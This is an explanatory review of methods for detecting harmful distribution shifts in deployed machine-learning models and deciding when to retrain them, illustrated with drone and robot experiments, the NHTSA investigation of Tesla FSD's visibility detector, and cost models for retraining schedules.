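The clearest evidence that the detector ignores harmless changes comes from a simulated drone that steers between cylindrical obstacles. Its cost is 0 if it stays at least 500 millimetres from them and rises towards 1 as it gets closer. The researchers changed the layout to four randomly placed obstacles, which made the expected cost only 0.02 lower than in training. They compared their detector with two common methods, maximum softmax probability and MaxLogit, which use low confidence in the network's output to detect shifts.

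| Detector | Batches flagged after the harmless change |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 100% |
| MaxLogit | 98.6% |
| Task-driven detector | 0.1% |

The two baselines also flagged environments that were easier than the training ones. But they flagged slightly harder environments more often than the task-driven detector did, because it tends to return "unknown" when the rise in cost is small.

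On a real Parrot Swing drone, with ten flights per setting, the detector gave an alert when a fan blew at full strength, about 5 metres a second. The drone's depth images do not show wind, so a detector that monitored only the images or the policy's output would have missed it. The detector gave no alert when the researchers narrowed the gaps between obstacles, although the evidence of harm reached at least 0.81, below the 0.95 needed for an alert.

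### Inputs or outcomes

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that only harmful shifts should trigger alarms, because needless alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run. Their method uses a labelled sample from before deployment to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's original error rate, and labelled data from use to compute a lower confidence bound on its current error rate. It raises an alert when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the user chooses, such as five percentage points.

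This works for any model whose loss has a known maximum, and it needs no special training procedure. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so our operator could check it after every new label without raising the false-alarm rate. The labels may arrive late, but they must come from a representative sample of flights. If the operator labelled only the yards that customers complained about, the estimated error rate would be far too high.

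Podkopaev and Ramdas altered pictures of handwritten digits with motion blur, zigzag lines or a slight displacement. Only displacement consistently and seriously harmed the performance of a network trained on clean digits, although it is arguably the mildest of the three to a human eye. How strange a picture looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much the change harms performance.

They also tested conformal martingales with a strangeness score based on the classifier's errors. The martingales behaved much the same during a slow harmless drift as during a slow harmful one, and detected only sharp drifts consistently.

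An outcome monitor can't give an alert until bad outcomes occur. In the Stanford docking test, the recency detector gave its alert nine episodes before the robot first failed, which a monitor that counted failed dockings could not have done. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using predicted costs in future. A cost based on near misses, like the distance from obstacles in their drone tests, can also provide some warning before a collision.

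Small increases in the failure rate take a long time to detect. By the formula for the task-driven detector, detecting a failure rate one percentage point above the bound takes about 16,000 episodes. For a fleet that makes 6,000 deliveries a day, that is less than three days if the operator knows the outcome of every flight. With 100 hand-labelled yards a day, it is more than five months. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that adapt to the variance of the errors, which can shorten the wait considerably when mistakes are rare. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose expected delay is shorter when the shift raises the expected loss by more.

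A long good record can also hide a recent problem, because the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas tracks the average error since monitoring began if the distribution may keep changing. Suppose the yard model is wrong 5 per cent of the time for 100 days and 20 per cent from then on. The average passes 10 per cent only after another 50 days. Starting a new test at each time point avoids this, but the guarantee then becomes a lower limit on the average wait for a false alarm, as with CUSUM.

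It makes sense for our operator to use both kinds of monitor. An input alert is a good reason to label more pictures, and evidence of more mistakes is a better reason to pay for retraining. But if a single mistake could injure somebody, the operator should restrict flights after an input alert alone, because the first evidence of a mistake may be an injury.

### Few labels or none

A successful delivery does not show that the yard model was right, since a drone can fail to detect a cable and still not hit it. To find such errors, someone has to label the pictures, which is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer labels. It uses a second model to guess the labels for unlabelled data, then corrects the result with a small labelled sample.

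Suppose the yard model is wrong on 6 per cent of the unlabelled pictures, judged by the second model's answers. A person also labels 100 pictures and finds eight mistakes, where the second model's answers imply five. Those answers understate the error rate by three percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9 per cent. In the full method, the weight given to the second model depends on how well its answers have matched the labels so far. If the second model is bad, the estimate remains unbiased but the alert comes later. The guarantee requires the labelled and unlabelled data to come from the same distribution.

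In their main image test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step. The average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their monitor gave an alert at about step 760, compared with about 800 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, while a monitor that used no labels gave none. The improvement of about 40 steps is modest, and the researchers allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm. They leave applications in robotics to future work.

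In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) use disagreement in place of labels. They train a model whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input. For each batch, their method draws many alternative sets of answers from this range and finds the set that differs most from the model's usual answers. It raises an alert if the difference is unusually large compared with batches from the original distribution.

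With the false-alarm rate set at 10 per cent, this method detected harmful shift in tissue images from different hospitals in 89 per cent of cases with batches of ten, and in 99 per cent with batches of 50. On heart-disease records, its average detection rate ranged from 25 to 69 per cent, and results varied widely between runs. The method's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labels. In practice, it detects a harmful shift only if the shift makes the alternative answers disagree more, so it can miss a shift that leads them all to make the same mistake.

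Another approach trains a separate model to estimate the deployed model's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 version by Amoukou and colleagues, which uses these estimates to distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. Zhang and colleagues object that this version's false-alarm guarantee needs hard-to-check assumptions about calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy.

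A method that uses only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the distribution of inputs does not. For example, a garden table rules out a landing but not a drop, so the correct label for the same picture depends on the task. If the pictures don't change, a second model's estimate of the errors won't change either, so the operator still has to label a small random sample.

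### Several monitors and one cause

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs several recency detectors at once to look for the cause of a shift. In its main example, an aircraft uses a camera to estimate its distance and angle from the centre line of a runway. One detector monitors the images and another the distances and angles. A deteriorating camera should change the images but not the aircraft's true path, while a new airport with a wider runway should change both.

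They tried this with the free-flyer from the docking tests. They started the robot about a metre from its usual position to imitate a new environment, and added noise to recorded images to imitate a failing sensor.

| Shift on the free-flyer | Mean steps to alert, recency detectors | Mean steps to alert, conformal martingales |
|---|---|---|
| New environment | 18.2 | 58.3 |
| Sensor degradation | 23.45 | 31.9 |

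Neither method gave a false alarm. But the researchers recorded only 30 runs from each starting position, so the 58.3 steps must include several images from the same run, which can undermine the false-alarm guarantee. A new starting position in the same laboratory is also a much milder change than a new airport.

In the flight simulator, the two detectors did not separate the causes as clearly as they should in theory. The researchers added a third detector for brightness and measured how long each took to respond to each kind of shift.

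| Shift | Image detector | Path detector | Brightness detector | Right detector first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor degradation | 15.51 | 26.15 | No alert | 100% |
| New environment | 22.72 | 16.41 | No alert | 100% |
| Darker images | 22.98 | 28.75 | 17.72 | 89% |

The image and path detectors eventually responded to all three shifts. Bad images worsen the aircraft's position estimates, so a failing camera also affects the path data. The diagnosis therefore depends on which detector gives the first alert, and the martingale guarantee does not cover the order of alerts. If the probability of a false alarm is limited to 1 per cent for each detector, the probability that at least one gives a false alarm could be as high as 3 per cent.

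The first alert also always points to a cause the engineers prepared for. If haze over a city dulled our drones' pictures, the image detector might respond first and point to faulty lenses. The operator would still have to compare drones and sites before replacing anything.

The main detector used by Prinster and colleagues can respond to either a concept shift or an extreme covariate shift, so they also run a separate martingale on the inputs to help tell which has occurred. If our operator saw more mistakes but no change in the pictures, that would suggest that the right answers had changed.

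### From diagnosis to response

Hindy and colleagues also measured how much the right diagnosis helps. The mean squared error of the aircraft's position estimates was 0.17 before the shift. The table gives the error after each response.

| Response | After sensor degradation | After a move to a new airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retraining with equal weight on all images | 0.549 | 0.430 |
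| Retraining with more weight on recent images | 0.428 | 0.225 |
| Replacing the sensor | 0.175 | 0.759 |

Replacing the sensor almost completely fixed the first problem and barely helped with the second. Retraining helped with both, but the error from a bad camera remained more than twice its original level.

In simulated lifetimes of 1,000 steps, repairing and retraining in response to alerts prevented all crashes, whereas a fixed maintenance schedule averaged 3.5 to 5.6 crashes. An untreated shift could cause a crash within 45 steps, so the result depends on quick repair. When scheduled maintenance was twice as frequent as the shifts, average error was lower than with alerts, but there were still 3.8 crashes.

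For our drones, the evidence about harm and the evidence about cause could lead to these responses:

| Evidence | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Duller pictures and more mistakes on particular drones | Scratched lenses | Repair those drones, and restrict them to good light until then |
| Different pictures and more mistakes in one suburb | Yards unlike those in the training data | Restrict flights there, label pictures and retrain |
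| More mistakes on unchanged pictures | New right answers, or a fault in new software | Restrict flights while engineers investigate, and retrain only if the right answers have changed |
| Different pictures but no more mistakes | A harmless shift, or too few labels to show the harm | Watch and label more pictures |

The operator may also want to know how much a repair would help before making it. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimate this by reproducing the observed changes on older data with known labels. They treat population changes separately from data pipeline faults. In tests with simulated faults, this generally improved their estimates of both current performance and the gain from repair.

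Our operator could select old labelled pictures to match the present mix of suburbs, dull them to imitate the scratched lenses, and count the yard model's mistakes with and without the dulling. The difference would estimate how many mistakes new lens covers would prevent, provided the dulling resembles the effect of the real scratches. The operator could check this estimate cheaply by first replacing the covers on a few drones.

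## Tesla: detecting poor camera visibility in cars the maker does not own

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Its on-board detector is meant to notice when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. Each warning concerns one moment in one trip, so it is not a shift alert, but a maker could count the warnings across its fleet to learn where and when its cameras have trouble, as long as the detector gives them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating crashes in which the warning may have come too late or not at all.

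### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) describes Teslas that crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. The investigation covered the estimated 2,410,002 cars equipped with the software.

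NHTSA first asked whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond to it. It now asks more narrowly whether the software detects its own degraded state and warns the driver in time. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary phase and opened a more detailed engineering analysis, in two documents both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The new phase covers 3,203,754 vehicles, including later model years, and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

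In the crashes it has reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, again with late or missing warnings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the poor visibility was affecting the driving.

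These findings concern particular crashes, and NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect. The agency writes that the data "raise concerns" about the detector, both as Tesla first deployed it and after an update. It still calls the defect "alleged" in its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

NHTSA also can't calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes alone. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but to calculate the risk in glare it would still need to know how many of those miles FSD drove in glare. Tesla could not get that figure from the detector's warnings, because the detector may be missing some glare.

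### Tesla's updates and its answers

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It developed the visibility detector as part of that change and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, and NHTSA's account doesn't mention a statistical alert from the fleet. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

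Tesla told NHTSA that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three or affected the other six. Even three may be an overestimate if engineers used some of these crashes to design the update, since software tends to do better on the cases used to design it.

Another change concerns the cameras. According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a breakthrough called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation from glare. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained on the call that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. This could preserve detail that processing loses in bright light, but it can't reveal a car hidden behind dust or fog. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the software versions that include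 the feature.

According to NHTSA, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. A less noticeable warning might make sense if drivers were learning to ignore it because of frequent false warnings, but it also makes a correct warning easier to miss.

Most of what Tesla has told NHTSA is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. Tesla made the same request for a presentation on photon counting in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). A third response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore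 know Tesla's side mainly through NHTSA's summaries.

The engineering analysis was still unresolved in late 2026. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about the nine crashes and photon counting. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October, describes the March upgrade as the latest step in the case. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027. It then either closes the case or presses for a recall, the formal procedure for remedying a safety defect.

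*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in crashes where FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, was reportedly in use. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about such crashes, so these can't simply be counted as visibility failures.

### How the fleet supplies training data

In June 2021, while Tesla was dropping radar, its then head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, described at a computer-vision conference how the company learned from customers' cars. A car records far more video than it can send, so engineers write triggers, conditions that make a car save a short clip for upload. One trigger was a disagreement between camera and radar. Another was a car ahead whose brake lights seemed to be on while it was speeding up. Karpathy's team used 221 triggers over about four months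 and collected a million ten-second clips.

The clips improved the network in a repeating cycle:

1. Engineers train a network on the data they have.
2. They send it to customers' cars in shadow mode, in which new software runs on the live camera pictures without controlling the car.
3. Triggers select clips in which the network's output looks wrong.
4. Larger models and human labellers work out the right answers for these clips. They have the benefit of hindsight, because a car hidden by spray at one moment may be in plain view a second later.
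5. Engineers retrain the network with the new clips, and the cycle starts again.

Karpathy said his team had gone through seven rounds of shadow mode. At a Tesla event that August, engineers described a case of poor visibility in which a truck threw up snow and the network lost the vehicle in front. They collected about 10,000 clips of similar scenes from the fleet and labelled them automatically within a week.

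When engineers use shadow mode to test steering or braking, they can't observe the results of the new software's choices. If the software would have braked and the driver didn't, the cameras record only what happened without braking. This matters less for a visibility detector, because a warning doesn't move the car and the cameras would have recorded nearly the same pictures with it. But shadow mode can't show whether drivers would have noticed the warning or how they would have responded.

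Tesla has published much less about its methods since then. NHTSA's July letter mentions two versions of the detector, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". The agency asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust each version's data included, and when Tesla expanded the data. The agency doesn't say whether triggers supplied those examples or what the triggers were.

NHTSA also asks about a Tesla post on X. The post claims that the company's cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes (about 206 million miles a day), and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. But the software can learn from a rare scenario only if something selects the clip for upload.

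### Missed warnings that never reach the training data

An imaginary fleet illustrates why the choice of trigger matters. Its cars collect poor-visibility clips only when the detector issues a warning. The public documents do not show that Tesla does this, and its 2021 triggers were more varied. In one month, the imaginary fleet meets 10,000 episodes of glare bad enough to need a warning. The detector works well in clear air but poorly in dusty air.

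| Conditions | Episodes needing a warning | Warned and uploaded | Missed and not uploaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare in clear air | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 |
| Glare in dusty air | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

The detector also gives 2,000 false warnings, so the engineers receive 10,000 clips, of which their labellers confirm 8,000. Dusty air accounts for a fifth of the real episodes but only a twentieth of the confirmed clips, so it looks like a minor problem. The detector misses a fifth of all real episodes and four-fifths of the dusty ones, but the engineers can't find any of the missed episodes in the uploads.

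Retraining on these clips can make the detector worse. Every correction in the new data is a case where the detector gave a warning and shouldn't have, so the easiest way to reduce errors on that data is to warn less often. Suppose the retrained detector gives only 500 false warnings but catches 300 dusty episodes instead of 400. The share of warnings that are correct rises from 80 to 94 per cent, but so does the number of missed episodes, from 2,000 to 2,100. Fewer dusty clips arrive the next month, and the engineers might conclude that the air has cleared.

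Training on the 400 dusty clips could still help the detector with the other 1,600, especially if the engineers gave the 400 extra weight. But nobody could tell from the uploads whether this had worked.

A fleet-wide shift alert based on warnings would have the same weakness. If a dry summer made dusty air more common (a covariate shift), the number of warnings would barely change. But a new warning threshold could change the number a lot without any change in the weather.

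In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for each detector's true and false positives and true and false negatives. Tesla can properly count the false negatives, which are the cases a detector missed, only in data it selected without relying on the warnings. NHTSA also asks what trade-offs Tesla saw when it reduced false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause.

### Signals from outside the detector

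The simplest remedy is to upload some trips at random, but this finds few misses. If the imaginary fleet makes 10 million trips a month, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about two of the 2,000 missed episodes. Engineers can find more by using the time and the car's position and heading to pick out trips towards a low sun. Suppose there are 200,000 such trips, containing 1,800 of the misses. A random 10,000 of them, or one in 20, would contain about 90 misses, which the engineers can multiply by 20 to estimate the group's total. They still need the plain random sample to look for the other 200 misses, which fall outside this group.

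Other signals can point to missed cases too, though each has gaps of its own.

| Signal | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking or a sudden takeover by the driver | A hazard that FSD did not respond to | Hazards the driver didn't see either |
| A vehicle ahead that vanishes, or first appears at close range | A moment when the cameras lost sight of it | A vehicle the cameras never picked up |
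| Weather reports and warnings from other cars nearby | A car that gave no warning in the same fog | A brief cloud of dust on an empty road |
| Radar on test cars | Objects the cameras failed to detect | Conditions the test cars never meet |
| A new detector in shadow mode | Cases that only the old detector missed | Cases that both missed |
| Crashes, complaints and lawsuits | Misses that did serious harm | Misses that happened to be harmless |

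NHTSA has asked for background material on "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, and its title doesn't show how often radar would have helped.

Tesla has also had trouble identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. It told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from doing so uniformly. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting, in which case the count of nine is too low.

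A separate NHTSA audit concerns crash reports that Tesla submitted late. A standing order required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash, but many arrived months after the crash itself. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem, which it says it has fixed (NHTSA, 2025). In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA says that communication faults in some cars may have affected reporting, and that some data sources were not identifying incidents as intended. The agency's list of potentially late reports includes one of the first four visibility crashes.

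Tesla learned of some crashes on that list in less automatic ways, such as mentions by employees, engineering reviews and data requests. These routes are slow and patchy, but they can work when a car's connection has failed.

### What customer ownership changes

Drivers decide when to use FSD, whereas an operator of delivery drones decides when they fly. In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA writes that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for choosing the operating limits. Tesla's publicity may add to the confusion. NHTSA has asked the company whether several public statements are accurate, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

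The driver is also the fallback if the detector fails, but glare from a low sun can impair both. Tesla monitors drivers' attention mainly with a cabin camera, and Digital Trends notes that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring won't activate if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers are more likely to wear sunglasses when heading into a low sun. The most dangerous cases are those in which FSD, the driver and the attention monitor all fail at once, and these cases produce no sudden takeover to trigger an upload.

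Tesla can send a software update to its cars over the air, but owners may postpone installing it. Tesla's 2026 airbag update for the Model 3 addressed a problem that affected more than 131,000 cars worldwide, and drivers had to check that the new version was installed, according to *Проблем с въздушните възглавници на Tesla Model 3* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Tesla told them they could keep using their cars, although the risk of injury in a side collision was higher without the update.

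Postponed updates also make it harder to tell whether a fix works. Owners who install updates at once may drive different cars on different roads from those who wait, so a difference in crash rates between the two groups may not come from the software. Tesla could avoid this by offering the update first to a random sample of cars. Even an update that reaches every car may not fix the problem. Digital Trends reports that Tesla updated Autopilot in a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, and that four months later NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate because some of the updated cars had crashed.

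Tesla could restrict FSD without the owner's help by programming it not to engage in bad conditions. If this depends on the visibility detector, FSD will stay available whenever the detector misses poor visibility. Weather reports could provide a separate check before the car enters a fog bank. Switching FSD off inside the fog is riskier because the driver who takes over may not be watching the road and may not see much either. NHTSA has asked Tesla how much time passes between detection, warning and disengagement.

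Tesla can't call millions of privately owned cars back to a depot. It could withdraw FSD and leave the cars in use, much as the 2023 update allowed it to suspend Autopilot's steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Owners would then drive themselves through the same glare and dust, so any gain in safety would depend on how safely they drive in those conditions compared with supervised FSD. Tesla could still test a repaired detector in shadow mode while owners drove.

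## Deciding when retraining is worth its cost

Retraining may cost more than it saves, even when an operator knows that a shift is harming its robots' work and has data that could correct the problem. Retraining takes computing time, and people must collect and clean the data and test the new model, which may also introduce new faults. A shift alert contains no information about these costs.

### A choice in every period

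Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat retraining as a yes-or-no choice that comes up once per period, for example every day. In each period the model makes N predictions, and each unit of loss costs e. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a success as 0, then e is simply the price of one failure. Retraining costs c. The best schedule minimizes the expected total

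C = Σ (e·N·p_t + c·θ_t)

over all periods t. Here θ_t is 1 if the operator retrains in period t and 0 if it keeps the old model, and p_t is the failure rate of whichever model is in use. Keeping the old model saves c but usually lets p_t rise. Dividing by eN leaves one number to describe the trade-off:

C/(eN) = α × (number of retrainings) + Σ p_t, where α = c/(eN)

An invented fleet has 1,000 warehouse robots that each make 500 picks a day. A failed pick costs $0.50, and retraining costs $200,000, including revalidation (repeating the tests that the old model passed). With daily periods, N is 500,000 and α is 200,000/250,000, or 0.8, so one retraining costs as much as failing at 80 per cent of a day's picks.

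### The square-root rule

Suppose that products and packaging change gradually, so that the failure rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day after each training, and that retraining brings it back to where it started. Each day of age adds 50 failed picks a day, which cost $25. After t days, the old model costs $25t a day more than a fresh one would. Over an interval of T days, the extra failures add up to 25T²/2, or $12.5T². Adding the price of retraining and dividing by T gives the average cost per day:

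A(T) = 200,000/T + 12.5T

| Days between retrainings | Retraining, per day | Extra failures, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $6,667 | $375 | $7,042 |
| 63 | $3,175 | $788 | $3,962 |
| 126 | $1,587 | $1,575 | $3,162 |
| 253 | $791 | $3,163 | $3,953 |
| 365 | $548 | $4,563 | $5,110 |

The total is lowest where its slope, −200,000/T² + 12.5, is zero. That makes T the square root of 16,000, or about 126 days. In general, if the failure rate rises by g per day, the best interval is

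T = √(2c/(eNg)) = √(2α/g)

With ten times as many robots (N = 10,000), the best interval shrinks by a factor of √10, to 40 days. Spreading the same $200,000 over more robots cuts the total cost per robot from $3.16 a day to $1.00.

At the best interval, the extra failures since the last training have cost the same as one retraining. An operator who doesn't know g can therefore keep a running total of what the extra failures cost and retrain when it reaches $200,000, provided failures rise at a roughly steady rate. The interval doesn't need to be precise, since an interval half or twice the ideal length costs only 25 per cent more.

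The rise g should include only failures that retraining can prevent. If worn suction cups cause half the rise, the best retraining interval is 179 days, and the cups need replacing in any case.

Whether retraining is worthwhile also depends on how long the fleet will stay in service. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule over T periods contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the most the failure rate can change when the training data is one period newer. For the invented fleet, L is 0.0001, so retraining can't be worthwhile if the robots will leave service within about 90 days of their last training. A direct calculation gives a break-even point of 179 days. Over a whole year the formula gives a limit of 275 retrainings, so it is useful for ruling out retraining over a short horizon but not for choosing a schedule.

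### Retraining at every alert

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) compares a cost-based rule called CARA with the simpler policy of retraining whenever a detector gives an alert. CARA estimates a staleness cost, the loss from keeping the old model, by testing that model on newly labelled data. It gives most weight to errors on data similar to users' current queries. If the price of studio flats changes but an estate agent's customers ask only about mansions, the agent gains little by retraining its price model.

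One version of CARA retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold. Another retrains when the total staleness cost since the last training passes a threshold, much like the running total above. A third retrains at fixed intervals. Each version uses the threshold or interval that would have minimized cost on past data.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tested these rules against two detectors, ADWIN and DDM, that monitor a model's errors and trigger retraining at every alert. The figures below are averages over a range of retraining costs. The last column compares each rule with the best retraining schedule chosen in hindsight.

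| Data | Rule | Retrainings | Accuracy | Cost above the best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | CARA, threshold | 2.4 | 68% | 8% |
| | ADWIN | 20.0 | 72% | 286% |
| | DDM | 11.6 | 73% | 157% |
| | Never retrain | 0 | 64% | 17% |
| Forest types | CARA, threshold | 16.6 | 66% | 26% |
| | ADWIN | 43.2 | 80% | 74% |
| | DDM | 26.0 | 76% | 57% |
| | Never retrain | 0 | 53% | 189% |

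On the electricity data, never retraining was much cheaper than retraining at every alert. But the detectors' models were more accurate on both datasets, by as much as 14 percentage points on forest types. The paper's abstract says CARA is more accurate than the detectors on real data, which holds when retraining is cheap but not for these averages. The cost measure also favours CARA, because it uses the same staleness estimate that CARA tries to minimize. The table does show that a detector can't adjust to the price of retraining, since ADWIN would trigger the same 20 retrainings whether each cost $2,000 or $200,000.

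### Forecasting from a few past models

CARA estimates how stale a model is now, but the value of retraining depends on future failure rates. The operator needs to forecast these for the present model and for models that don't exist yet. Regol and colleagues do this with a method called UPF, which learns from a handful of past models. Testing each old model on data from later periods shows how quickly its performance declined. In their main experiments, seven past periods supplied just 21 of these results.

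The method works as follows:

1. Fit a linear regression to the past error rates. Its inputs are the period in which the model was trained, the period of the test data, the gap between them, and the change in average inputs between the two latest datasets.
2. Turn each forecast into a probability distribution over error rates from 0 to 1, to allow for uncertainty.
3. Add up the forecast losses and retraining costs to the end of the planning period, once for retraining now and once for keeping the old model. Later choices follow the same rule.
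4. For each option, find the total that it has a 95 per cent chance of staying below, and choose the option with the lower figure.
5. Refit the regression when new results arrive.

Using the 95 per cent figure makes the choice more cautious when forecasts are uncertain. It gave lower costs than using the median on five of six datasets.

The researchers tested UPF on electricity prices, flight delays, online reviews, video game reviews, wildlife photographs and two artificial datasets. They compared it with CARA and with three detectors, each at two sensitivity settings. The table gives results for electricity prices over eight periods, first with a high retraining cost and then with a low one. Costs are in units of eN.

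| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA, threshold | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

UPF came very close to the best schedule when retraining was expensive. When retraining was cheap, UPF still beat the other methods but retrained less than half as often as it should have. Over the full range of retraining costs, it had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. UPF's advantage over the next best method ranged from less than 0.1 per cent on reviews to 18 per cent on animal photographs. On the video-game critiques, when retraining was cheap, UPF retrained about as often as it should have but at the wrong times.

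An operator will rarely know α exactly. In Regol and colleagues' test on the video-game data, the cost rose by more than 1 per cent only when the estimate of α was badly wrong, and overestimates raised the cost more than underestimates did. But none of the seven datasets comes from robots, and every mistake in them counts the same.

### Schedules against alerts

A fixed schedule wastes money on retraining when nothing has changed, which detectors can avoid. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a test in which an alert-driven loop never retrained on a stream without a shift, while a periodic schedule did so three times. On streams with a shift, the loop was more expensive than the schedule in two of three cases, because it reacted late and too little. When retraining itself had a substantial cost, the loop was no longer detectably more expensive on any stream.

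In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran a larger comparison, with 3,933 runs on artificial data, network traffic and loan records. Each policy had a fixed budget of retrainings, and the old model stayed in use while its replacement was being prepared. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, retraining on a plain schedule beat both kinds of alert under sudden and gradual changes, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on the artificial data. Alerts did better only when conditions kept switching back and forth.

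The alerts performed worse for different reasons. A simple error threshold used most of its budget on random fluctuations before the real change, and ADWIN missed gradual changes. In a set of card-payment records that Dasari rejected for the main comparison, 190 of 428 input features had shifted, but the model's performance did not consistently fall. ADWIN nevertheless used its whole budget before the intended change in 51 of 54 settings.

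These results depend partly on the experimental design. On the artificial data the change always came halfway through, so an evenly spaced schedule always had about half its budget left at that point. A detector with a limited false-alarm rate, like the Stanford recency detector, would also waste less of its budget on noise. When the models learned a little from every new example, the choice of policy made no practical difference, but a robot operator that must test each change before release can't easily let its models learn this way.

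### When the rise isn't steady

The square-root rule fails badly after a sudden shift. Suppose a supplier switches to glossy bags and the warehouse robots' failure rate jumps by two percentage points overnight. The extra failures cost $5,000 a day. If the next scheduled retraining is 100 days away, waiting costs $500,000, so the operator should retrain sooner. A jump of 0.1 points would cost only $25,000 over the same period, so retraining could wait. After an alert, the operator has to measure the failures and redo the calculation. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a retraining trigger that learns from a model's recent errors.

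Retraining on the day of the alert may be too soon, because there are few examples of the new bags. Suppose a model trained after three days removes half of the jump in failures, while one trained after 14 days removes nine-tenths. Over the 100 days, the extra failures cost $257,500 with the early model and $113,000 with the later one. Waiting another 11 days saves $144,500, even though the extra failures cost $5,000 a day until the model is replaced.

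The right amount of data for retraining varies a great deal. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain after Drift*, found that a small neural network did best on a simulated chemical plant when it retrained on 512 readings after each shift, but that the same number gave its worst results on recordings of human movement. Their method, CALIPER, estimates how much data is enough without training the full model. It predicts each new reading from earlier ones taken in similar states, and repeats this with increasing weight on the closest matches. Retraining begins when there are enough close matches and the accumulated error never rises as their weight increases, a sign that the new data contain a consistent pattern.

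CALIPER's choices generally came close to the best fixed amount or improved on it. The method needs a stream in which each reading depends on the last, such as a robot's joint positions, so it would not apply directly to separate photographs of bags.

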